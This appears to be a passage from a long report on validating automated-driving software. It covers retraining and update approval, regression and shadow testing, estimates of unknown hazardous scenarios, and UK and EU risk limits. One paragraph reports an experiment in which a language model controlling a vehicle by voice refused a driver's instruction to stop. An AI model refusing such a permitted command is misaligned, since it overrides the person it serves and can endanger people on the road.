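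For a learned component, the hardest item on the list is whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification", in the English wording of Glama's unofficial copy, *UN Regulation No. 156*. The braking tests still apply after an update that changes a symbol on the dashboard. But if an update contains a retrained pedestrian detector, the car may fail a test it used to pass, even though its functions, sensors and top speed are the same. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether the old results still apply, using a process that the authority has checked and may check again at any time.

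Under the UN's guidance on AI in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, updates to AI functions shall not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. OICA's 2022 position, taken literally, is stricter because every new version of approval-relevant AI software would go back to the approval authority. A manufacturer that retrains a detector to recognise wheelchair users could reasonably call the change insignificant under the guidance and still need approval under OICA's position.

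Regulators know this is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the UN experts on automated driving listed "system updates and thresholds" among their topics for future work, and that they expect to produce intermediate drafts of amendments to the new automated-driving rules by January 2028.

Authorities may also struggle to challenge a manufacturer's judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a proposal for a UN group on AI, authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, no authority has to approve the update.

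### Thirty days or twelve years

The most cautious course would be to discard the old driving evidence and start again with each release. Whether this is practical depends on what the manufacturer wants to show. A fleet of 100 test cars, each covering 1,000 km a day, would need 30 days to drive the 3.0 million km that would support a limit of one unwanted braking event per million km. The same fleet would need about 12 years to drive the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths.

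Release intervals are much closer to the shorter figure. In the school-bus case, Waymo's faulty release was dated 20 August 2025, and its cars began to receive corrected software 77 days later. A 30-day test fits into such an interval, but if the car does something dangerous and the engineers have to start again, the second test may not fit.

The 12-year test is impractical because, at four releases a year, another 48 versions would appear before the test of the first one ended. Finishing it within three months would take about 4,900 test cars. Manufacturers can therefore retest for common failures by driving, but for the rarest harms they have to carry over evidence from earlier versions or find a substitute for driving.

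### Replaying old drives

The cheapest way to carry safety evidence over to new software is to replay recorded sensor data through it. Betschinske and colleagues accept that this can replace a separate road test after each software change, provided developers have validated the replay and not changed the hardware. Even a different test vehicle can make the recordings less reliable, because the way a car vibrates can affect its sensors' measurements. Recordings also become less relevant as traffic changes.

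Replay is also limited because even a better recording shows only what happened while the old software, or a person, was driving. For example, the new detector might report a pedestrian 10 m earlier than the old one did, so the car would brake sooner. From that moment on, the recorded images are wrong because they come from a car that kept its speed. They also cannot show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time, or whether the pedestrian would have stepped out on seeing the car slow down.

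Replaying a recorded drive gives good evidence of what a detector reports, but not of what happens once the car acts on the report. Engineers can simulate the rest of the scene, though they then need evidence that the simulated people react as real people would.

### Errors that the old version did not make

Most teams would also test a new version on situations in which earlier versions failed. This collection, called a regression suite, helps check that old faults have not returned, but it can give a misleading picture of a retrained network. Suppose a replay of 100,000 encounters with pedestrians gives these invented results.

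| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detected** | 99,870 | 30 |
| **Old version missed** | 50 | 50 |

The total number of misses has fallen from 100 to 80. The regression suite contains the 100 encounters that the old version missed, and the new version passes 50 of them. The 30 new misses are not in the suite because the old version handled those encounters correctly. If most of those 30 pedestrians are children, the update may have made the car more dangerous near schools even though it misses fewer pedestrians overall. To find such errors, the team has to replay the old successes as well as the old failures.

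Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon call these errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), a paper on image classifiers. They propose a training method that gives extra weight to examples the old model classified correctly. The method produces fewer negative flips, but a team still has to look for those that remain.

Carmakers rarely publish how many new errors a retrained network makes, so the best-known regressions in cars come from recalls. After Waymo's August 2025 release, its cars drove past stopped school buses. In October 2021, an update to Tesla's driver-assistance software caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. Tesla withdrew the update within about a day and recalled 11,704 cars. The cause was faulty communication between two chips, not retraining, but the case shows how quickly an update can undo a behaviour that had worked.

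Tesla could return to the previous version, which it already had evidence about. This is a great advantage of rolling back, as long as traffic and the rest of the car have not changed since. Regulation 156 requires that a car be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails or is interrupted, according to the copy on Glama. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

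### Running the new model silently

Manufacturers can test a new model on current traffic through silent testing, also called shadow testing. The new model runs alongside the old one in customers' cars and receives the same sensor data, but has no connection to the steering or brakes. The car records where the two models disagree.

Large fleets make this fast. If 100,000 cars each run the new model for 40 km a day, they cover 3.0 million km in less than a day and 275 million miles in about 111 days. The new model's mistakes endanger nobody during that time.

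Silent testing works best for errors that don't depend on what happens after the model's decision. If the new model commands an emergency stop on an empty road, engineers know the car would have braked unnecessarily. They can count these commands and compare the total with the limit for unwanted braking.

Silent testing is much weaker for behaviour that develops over several seconds. Suppose the new software would edge forward at a junction where the old software waits. Other drivers might let the car in, brake sharply or speed up to close the gap. In a silent test the old software still controls the car, so other drivers react to a waiting car and the data contain no response to the new behaviour. Only driving with the new version can show that response, which is a good reason to follow a silent test with a small release.

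Comparing two models also won't reveal a pedestrian that both miss. When the models disagree, someone has to find out which was right. At one disagreement per 100 km, the fleet in the example would produce 40,000 a day, so analysts could examine only a sample.

### Tracing what a change affects

In a change-impact analysis, engineers list everything a change could affect and repeat only the tests that depend on something in that list. If they correct a formula for braking distance, they do not have to retest the parking camera. Regulation 156 relies on the same idea when it requires manufacturers to identify which systems depend on the updated one.

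Retraining a neural network can alter millions of parameters at once, and engineers generally cannot tell which of them affect a particular behaviour, such as recognising wheelchair users. They therefore have to re-examine the whole network and everything that uses its output. Earlier tests of the brakes and the radar on their own remain valid.

Engineers have to trace the output of changed software through the other features that use it. In Waymo's school-bus case, an analysis of only the changed prediction software would have missed the older feature that acted on its output.

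### Assuming that the update is no worse

Engineers usually expect an update to be an improvement, and Bayesian methods let them use that expectation to shorten a test. Suppose they are 90% sure that the new version brakes needlessly once per 10 million km, and the alternative is that it does so twice per million km. After 1.3 million km without needless braking, they can be 99% sure of the better rate. If they had started only 50% sure, they would have needed 2.4 million km.

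The initial belief reduces the required driving by almost half, so it needs good evidence. A record of earlier updates could provide some. However, to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its updates do no harm, a company needs 29 harmless updates in a row. At four a year, that takes more than seven years. The company also has to show that each update was harmless, and it will seldom have enough data to do that for rare accidents.

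Even a perfect record across earlier updates may not apply to the next one, which could change something they did not. ISO 21448 allows teams to use knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in architecture or function can alter a system's behaviour considerably. Assuming that the record still applies is more reasonable for a routine addition of training data than for a new type of network.

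### End-to-end driving models

All these methods work better when a car's software consists of separate parts. In an end-to-end system, a single model does everything, so engineers have no internal boundary at which to stop a change-impact analysis. Developers might add recordings of roundabouts to the training data and find that the car now follows lorries more closely on motorways. Replay also helps less, because the model's output is the driving, and a recording stops being valid as soon as the retrained model drives differently from the recorded drive.

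The team therefore has to check the car's whole behaviour after every retraining, and checking more behaviours produces more false alarms. If it compares the old and new versions on 200 behaviours, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a harmless update will appear worse on about ten.

### Language models that somebody else trains

Large language models add another difficulty because carmakers usually obtain them from other companies. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examine the use of these models in vehicle control. They point out that a carmaker using another company's model controls neither the training data nor the training decisions. They also cite a 2023 finding that further training on apparently harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, can have unintended effects.

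Their experiment used Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a vehicle by voice. A speech-recognition program transcribes the driver's words, a language model interprets them, and the system executes the resulting command. The researchers gave four models the same 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking.

One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models responded in less than 0.1 seconds, but some that did better on other tasks took many seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m in 0.1 seconds and 42 m in three seconds. Feakins and colleagues present the results as evidence that such failures exist, but do not estimate how often they would happen in everyday driving.

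Results like these apply only to the model version tested, and suppliers replace their models often. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. A carmaker could similarly find that an updated model responds less reliably to the command to stop.

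If the model runs on the supplier's servers, its behaviour can change without any update to the car. Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, so it is doubtful whether such a change would count. The carmaker could insist on a fixed version and test each replacement before switching to it. It could also restrict the model to requests that cannot cause harm, such as choosing a destination.

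### Frozen models and adaptation within limits

The simplest way to keep evidence valid is to freeze the model between releases, so that every car provides evidence about the same network. If each car learned separately, a car that drives 40 km a day would need about 205 years to cover 3.0 million km, and its network would keep changing during that time. Investigators could not reliably reproduce an accident unless the car had saved the exact parameters it was using when the accident happened.

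On-vehicle learning also lacks a dependable source of correct answers, because nobody labels the images in a customer's car. A detector that learns from its own output may therefore assign higher confidence to its mistakes, for example after repeatedly classifying a person standing still as a statue.

But the car itself still changes. Sensors age, tyres wear, and a new windscreen can leave the camera slightly tilted. Suppose a camera 1.4 m above a flat road estimates a pedestrian's distance from the angle to the person's feet. If the pedestrian is 50 m away, a half-degree tilt changes the estimate to about 38 m or 73 m, depending on the direction. A car that corrects its camera alignment while driving is safer than one that waits months for an update.

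Advocates of bounded adaptation would allow such corrections within a range that engineers have tested before release. Choosing the range is difficult. In the camera example, a wrong correction of just over 0.03 degrees would put the estimate off by 1 m, the largest error allowed in Werling and colleagues' example requirement. A range that narrow would be harmless but could not correct a tilt of half a degree. To allow a larger correction, the car needs an independent check, such as a comparison with distances measured by radar or lidar.

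The number of adjustable values also has to stay small. Three values have eight combinations of extremes, which engineers can test, but 20 values have more than a million. Bounded adaptation is therefore reasonable for a camera angle or an estimate of tyre grip, but not for the millions of parameters in a pedestrian detector. Retraining the detector at the manufacturer and freezing each version is better, because engineers can then at least test the network customers will receive.

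## Whether unknown dangerous scenarios can be estimated before release

A frozen network that has passed every test will still meet situations that no test contained, and some of them will be dangerous. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer is expected to show that the risk from these unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough. If engineers can put an upper limit on that risk, they can stop testing once the limit is acceptable. Otherwise, release has to rest on reviewers' judgement and on monitoring afterwards. A statistical release target therefore depends on such a limit, while the arguments for safety cases and staged deployment are strongest when engineers can't set one.

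The limit has to apply to risk rather than to the number of scenarios, because one common scenario can cause more harm than a thousand rare ones. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the areas in the standard's diagram of known and unknown scenarios represent the number of scenarios.

### Rare variants, new kinds and changed roads

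Some unknown scenarios are just unusual versions of familiar ones. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of a car following another that brakes abruptly. At most distances and speeds nothing dangerous happens, so random testing uses almost all its runs on safe cases.

Testers can concentrate on the dangerous cases instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car ahead brakes hard at a very short distance in one encounter out of 10,000, and that one in 100 of those ends in a collision. A million random simulations would produce one collision on average. Simulating 10,000 of these dangerous encounters would produce about 100, and the testers could divide the resulting collision rate by 10,000 to get the rate for ordinary driving. This works because the testers know which conditions matter and how often those conditions occur.

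Engineers do not know the risk posed by a kind of scenario that nobody has listed. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) distinguish inaccuracy in a model from ontological uncertainty, where the model omits something important. In their example of a universe with two planets, more observations improve the estimate of the orbits, until an unsuspected third planet makes the whole model wrong. Gansch and Adee, who work at Bosch, conclude that engineers can never completely rule out such gaps in open traffic.

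A new kind of scenario can consist entirely of familiar things. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two scenes with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman explains in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that any respectable training set will include all three objects, but may not include the combination.

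Experts' lists of conditions can easily miss dangerous combinations. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tree of conditions for a robot's emergency brake, with branches such as weather, snow and heavy snow. The first round added one condition at a time, which makes causes easier to identify but cannot reveal a danger that arises only when two conditions occur together.

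Recorded data can sometimes show that a list of triggering conditions is incomplete. If a model of perception errors includes every relevant condition, about 50 of 1,000 scenes should exceed a 5% significance threshold by chance. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) attributes any excess to a condition missing from the model. But the method needs scenes in which the error has already happened.

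### The heavy-tail argument

Engineers find and fix new kinds of danger through test drives, but Koopman (2018) argues in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that this may hardly help. He imagines a car that has one unsafe surprise per million miles. Over a billion test miles, it has about 1,000 surprises, and engineers fix every kind they see. How much safer the fixes make the car depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

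| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

With 100,000 kinds of dangerous scenario, the engineers do ten times as much repair work as with 100 but remove only 1% of the danger. The fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles to encounter half of the kinds. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because its many rare events together make up much of the total.

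The figures are invented, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Nobody has shown that dangerous surprises on real roads follow such a distribution. In a later essay, Koopman states more firmly that there are too many edge cases to catch them all, and adds that retraining may fail to fix even the ones engineers have found. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to ISO 21448. If the tail is heavy, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios for high confidence might cost more than any developer could afford, even if the car handles all the known ones.

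This is a strong objection to finding failures by driving and then fixing them, but it does not show that the remaining danger cannot be measured. In both columns of the table, the fleet correctly measures a rate of one surprise per million miles before the fixes. If that rate were acceptable, the manufacturer could release the car without knowing most kinds of surprise.

### Estimating the chance of something new

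Statisticians can even estimate how much of the danger comes from kinds nobody has seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this during the Second World War while working on the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ the number of types that occur exactly once. If a team has 10,000 observations and 400 types occur once, the chance is 4%.

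To see why, suppose one of the 10,000 observations is removed at random. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 if that type occurred only once, as 400 types did. The same reasoning works for types with little data. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives a general version, which uses the number of types seen twice to estimate the chance that the next observation belongs to a type seen once. If 150 types occur twice, that chance is about 2 × 150 / 10,000, or 3%.

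The method distinguishes the two cases in Koopman's example. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 of the 1,000 or so surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next is of a new kind is about 99%. If there are 100 kinds, almost none would occur only once, and the chance is close to zero. A team could therefore learn from its own records whether fixing individual surprises is likely to help.

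A discovery curve plots the number of types found against the distance driven, and it flattens as new types become rare. With Koopman's 100 types, the curve would be almost flat by the end of the test, but with 100,000 it would still be rising in a nearly straight line. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for species and extends such curves to predict what further testing will find.

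Estimating how many kinds of danger remain undiscovered is much harder. Biologists use capture-recapture, which two reviewers can also use to estimate the number of undiscovered flaws in a safety case. If two test fleets each find 50 kinds of danger and 20 are the same, the estimate is 50 × 50 / 20 = 125 kinds in total. But suppose there are really 20 common kinds, which every fleet meets, and 10,000 rare ones, each with a 0.3% chance of turning up in a fleet's test. Each fleet would again find about 50 kinds, with about 20 in common, so the estimate would still be about 125, which is too low by a factor of 80. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) explains, using rabbits as an example, that if some are harder to catch than others, no amount of data can rule out a large hidden population.

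Good-Turing avoids this problem because it estimates the total probability of all unseen types rather than their number. It still assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving, and test drives often violate both assumptions. If a car passes each unusual set of roadworks once on the way out and once on the way back, every type occurs twice and the estimate falls to zero, even though the team learned nothing about other roads on the return trip.

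Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that representative data have to come from customers' cars. To save storage and bandwidth, their proposed method reduces each drive to standard actions, such as a lane change or braking, with curves for position and speed. That should work well for measuring how often known manoeuvres occur. It is less suited to finding new kinds of scenario, because the standard actions may not be able to represent something like a mattress on the road.

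### Who decides what counts as a new type

All these estimates also depend on how the team sorts its observations into types. If "pedestrian crossing" is a single type, a test fleet will soon stop finding new types, but if types also differ by clothing, posture, light and carried objects, almost every pedestrian is a new one. Ideally, the car would behave the same way in every case of a given type, but the team is testing because it does not know where the car's behaviour changes.

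*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much finer sorting can thin the data, using recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 types, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer sorting, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five recordings. The paper calculates this figure from observed frequencies, which give every unseen type a probability of zero, so it measures how thin the data are and is not a Good-Turing estimate of the probability of unseen types.

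Published applications of Good-Turing to driving data are hard to find, but Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) tried a related method in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They treat scenarios like picture cards that a collector buys in sealed packets. They took 9,841 three-second scenes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and used a neural network to sort them by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. They then added an imaginary new category and simulated drawing scenes until every category had turned up. The table gives the number of scenes needed for 95% confidence.

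| Frequency of the new category | 64 known categories | 128 known categories | 253 known categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 scenes | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 scenes | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 scenes | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

If a new category occurs in 1 in 1,000 scenes, the 9,841 scenes are more than enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128. Finding the new category alone would take about 3,000 scenes with either number of categories. With 128, the rule requires many more because every known category must also appear, and finer sorting creates some very rare ones. Roßberg and colleagues say there is still no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

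The 95% also gives limited reassurance because it applies to only one new category. If there were 100 new categories, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, about five would probably be missing after 3,000 scenes. The frequencies differ from those on the motorway because the researchers balanced the data so that about two-thirds of the scenes lead to a lane change. Even the rarest category in the table is common by safety standards. It would occur about every 83 hours if three-second scenes followed one another without a gap.

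Coverage measures are simpler, but they describe the recorded driving, not everything that can happen on the road. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from the highD motorway dataset. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one category. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100%. Adding a "driving on motorway" category would do the same but give engineers almost no useful information.

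A low score shows where to look for missing categories, but a high score is only weak evidence that none are missing, because an object that the recordings left out cannot lower it. De Gelder and his co-authors therefore distinguish coverage from completeness, and leave completeness to future research. *scenario.center* (2024) adds that, without knowing the application, nobody can argue that a whole database is complete.

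### Why rarity does not limit harm

Suppose a team solves these problems and finds that only one encounter in 100,000 is of a new type. A car that has ten encounters an hour would then meet a new type every 10,000 hours. In the most pessimistic case, every such encounter would kill somebody, and the death rate would be 10,000 times the human rate of ten fatal injuries per billion hours in BMW's example. To match human drivers on that assumption, the car could meet a new type only once every 100 million hours.

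The team therefore needs evidence about how the car handles new types of scenario. If none of the 400 types that occurred once in the earlier example led to dangerous behaviour, the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.75% of encounters with new types are dangerous. Multiplying this limit by the 4% chance of meeting a new type gives an upper limit of about three dangerous new encounters in 10,000.

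But the team could have got the same figure without sorting the encounters, because 10,000 encounters with no dangerous behaviour support a limit of 3/10,000 for all kinds of danger combined. Good-Turing can show whether further fixes are worthwhile, but here it does not shorten the test drive. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each poorly covered type by its consequences, which is sensible for types on the list but impossible for types nobody has imagined.

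A rare event can also affect many cars at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that turns off all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis handle it, the other 20 fail at the same time and may block ambulances. An average failure rate per kilometre does not show this, because it counts 20 simultaneous failures the same as 20 spread over years.

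### Generated scenarios and learned simulators

Developers can generate rare scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviews the methods available before 2023, based on 159 relevant articles from the 892 found. It examines whether the generated scenarios cover the operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and whether they help to reduce the unknown hazardous area.

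Birkemeyer and colleagues found limitations in every technique they reviewed. Methods based on recorded drives produced realistic scenarios but depended on what the recordings contained. Optimisation methods searched for situations in which a particular system fails, but explored little of the remaining range of scenarios. Every automated method that addressed all layers of a scenario, from the road to the weather, still lacked something, such as gravel, motorbikes, snow or a broken bulb in a traffic light. Birkemeyer and colleagues thought that covering a restricted domain was possible, and recommended combining the techniques.

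Developers have since built learned world simulators, neural networks trained on large amounts of video and driving data. Wayve presented one called GAIA-1 in 2023. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and lidar data, including scenes with tornadoes and elephants. These simulators produce far more varied scenes than most of the methods Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed, so their finding about missing gravel and snow is probably out of date.

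The concern that artificial scenarios may not represent the real world remains. A generated scene may contain an elephant because somebody asked for one or because the training data suggested it, but neither shows how often elephants stand on roads. Applying Good-Turing to generated scenes would estimate the chance that the simulator's next scene will be of a new kind, rather than the chance that a car will meet one on the road. To test the simulator, a developer could train it on recordings up to a certain date and use it to generate scenarios. The developer could then check how many of the new kinds of scenario that its cars met in the following year had already been generated. A high share would be good evidence that the simulator finds unknown scenarios, although the test would include only the kinds that the cars detected.

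### What a limit can cover

Even a perfect sample cannot account for later changes, such as the arrival of electric scooters in a city. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to reconsider the risk when the environment or traffic rules change. Manufacturers can detect such changes by recalculating the share of new types every month. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would be a good reason to investigate, but the cars would already have encountered the change. de Gelder and colleagues also distinguish the conditions a system was designed for from those it encounters, and say that researchers still have to work out how to measure the difference.

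Engineers can therefore estimate an upper bound on how often a car behaves dangerously, including in ways nobody has listed, provided that the test roads resemble the roads after release and somebody notices the behaviour. For unwanted braking, this bound gives them a defensible point at which to stop testing, but for deaths they usually can't establish it in time for the release decision. They cannot put a bound on the number of kinds of dangerous behaviour they have missed, the harm from the worst of them, or the effect of future changes.

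The risk from unknown scenarios depends on how the car responds to them. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argued that automated vehicles need to detect surprises and stay safe during them. Robotaxi companies now use remote assistants to help cars do this, and Koopman considers these assistants essential outside very restricted conditions. But the car first has to recognise that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Developers can measure how often a car calls for help in surprises they have recorded or invented, and whoever approves the release has to judge whether it will also call for help in other surprises.

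## How much residual risk is acceptable, and who decides

A stopping rule compares a car's risk with a tolerable level. Tests cannot determine that level, because it depends on how much harm people should accept in return for the benefits. Even a manufacturer that knew its car's exact death rate, including deaths in scenarios nobody foresaw, would not know whether to sell the car until someone had set a tolerable level.

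ISO 21448 defines an acceptance criterion as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", but does not specify what level is unreasonable. Putze and colleagues found that the standard applies the term "acceptance criterion" to injuries in some places and to hazardous behaviour in others. The difference matters because hazardous behaviour such as needless braking usually injures nobody.

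### Four principles for setting the limit

The standard does name four principles that a team may use to justify its choice. Betschinske and colleagues list them with the data each requires.

| Principle | What it demands | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth | Costs and effects of further safety measures |
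| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Add very little to the lowest death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics |
| At least as good overall (GAME or GAMAB, from the French) | Be no more dangerous than a comparable existing system | Accident statistics, or limits already accepted for such systems |
| Positive risk balance | Cause less harm than human driving | Estimates of the harm prevented and the harm caused |

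ALARP does not set an acceptable rate of harm. Suppose an extra sensor costs €200 per car and would prevent two deaths over the life of 100,000 cars. If society values preventing a death at €4 million, the sensors would cost €20 million for a benefit of €8 million. One assessor may find a cost-to-benefit ratio of 2.5 excessive, while another may demand the sensor unless the ratio reaches ten. If the price falls to €50, the sensor costs less than the benefit and the team has to fit it. The acceptable risk therefore falls as technology gets cheaper, which is attractive, but a company cannot know years in advance what level of risk will be acceptable.

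MEM does produce a number. Railway engineers developed it from the death rate of children aged about 5 to 15, the group least likely to die, for which they use 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. For someone who spends 400 hours a year in an automated car, the limit is

10⁻⁵ deaths per year / 400 hours per year = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour

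The acceptable hourly risk depends heavily on how long a person spends in the vehicle. A passenger who rides for 100 hours a year could accept 10⁻⁷ per hour, but someone who works in the vehicle for 2,000 hours a year would need a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹. The starting figure is also old, and children in rich countries now die less often, so an updated calculation would give a stricter limit.

Under GAMAB, the developer of a driverless shuttle might compare it with an ordinary bus. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, analysed national accident data to provide reference levels for such comparisons. GAMAB applies to overall risk, so a shuttle may be worse than a bus in one respect if it is better in another.

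In 2017, a German government ethics commission made a positive risk balance, meaning an overall reduction in risk, a condition for licensing automated driving. Betschinske and colleagues read the emergency braking example in ISO 21448 as applying this condition, since the system must not cause more rear-end collisions than it could prevent. They add that such systems cannot prevent every rear-end collision. If a system prevents 40%, the earlier limit of one unwanted braking per million km should fall to 0.4, and the test distance required without an unwanted braking rises from 3.0 to 7.5 million km.

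These principles can give very different limits for the same car, and ISO 21448 does not rank them. A team that picks one after seeing its test results could choose whichever the car already meets. Werling and colleagues avoid this by fixing BMW's criterion when they define the product.

### The EU's indicative figure

The EU has published a numerical risk limit, but it is not binding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that drive within a set area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. It requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria. In a footnote, it adds that an "indicative" limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, "could be considered". The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle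 poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre, calls the footnote "merely one example" and suggests that a more suitable threshold could be worked out for each use and operational design domain. The criterion may be qualitative, and a manufacturer need not use accident data if none are available for a truly comparable service.

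In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed the rules to allow unlimited production of cars that park themselves, while other driverless vehicles are still capped at 1,500 registrations per type per year. For parking, the approval authority now sets the pass/fail criteria. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or objects in its path. A no-collision rule is realistic at walking pace in a car park because the car can nearly always stop.

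Demonstrating the EU figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the formula for test distances. A hundred vehicles running day and night would need 34 years. A fleet of 1,500, each working 12 hours a day, would need about four and a half, but those vehicles would already be carrying passengers. The MEM limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ is four times stricter and would take 120 million hours. The two limits are not quite comparable, because MEM applies to the risk to one person, while the EU figure counts everyone who dies in a crash involving the vehicle.

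Counting by the hour also favours slow vehicles. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a shuttle averaging 15 km/h is allowed 6.7 deaths per billion km, and a car averaging 60 km/h only 1.7. A limit averaged over all kinds of driving can also be too lenient for some of them. In BMW's worked example, human drivers cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The EU regulation does not cover the system in that example, but a manufacturer that borrowed its figure of 10⁻⁷ could sell a car that causes ten times as many deaths per hour as human drivers.

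### Which human driver to compare with

Three of the four principles can lead a team to use human driving as the benchmark, and the risk limit then depends on which drivers the team chooses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's drivers cause ten deaths per billion km, and that drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 5% of the distance but cause 40% of the deaths. The other drivers then cause six deaths in 950 million km, or about 6.3 per billion km. If careful and competent drivers cause half as many deaths per km as those other drivers, their rate is about 3.2 per billion km.

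| Human baseline | Deaths per billion km | Distance without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 10 | 300 million km |
| Sober, rested and attentive drivers | 6.3 | 475 million km |
| Careful and competent drivers | 3.2 | 950 million km |

Using the careful driver as the benchmark instead of the average one more than triples the amount of testing required. The figure in the last row is also the hardest to replace with real data, because police record whether a driver was drunk but nobody keeps accident statistics for careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain. Courts use it to judge how someone drove on a particular occasion, which does not require a crash rate.

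A national average crash rate includes old vehicles without automatic braking, so a new automated car may look safer partly because it is new. A fairer comparison would use people driving recent models on the same streets.

### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain has considered more openly than most countries which human driver automated vehicles should be measured against. Its Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and a driver who is safer than average. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In its own consultation, the UK government (2022) proposed the competent and careful driver, which it described as safer than the average driver. Of the respondents, 56% were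 in favour and 39% against.

Parliament then wrote two aims into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads must be safer with them than without. The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft, which sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives 9 September as the closing date for comments. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft.

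The draft has ten principles and no numerical target. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably and stay within the limits of their design. The government says it left out a target because trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, local crash data are unreliable in places, and crash statistics arrive after the authorisation decision. It also rejected a standard above "careful and competent" because nobody has defined one and extra requirements could delay the safety benefits.

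The objection about small trials applies to proving, before authorisation, that vehicles meet a target. It is a weaker reason not to publish a target, because the transport secretary must report every year on whether the vehicles meet the Act's two aims. Publishing a figure would commit the government in advance to a definition of failure.

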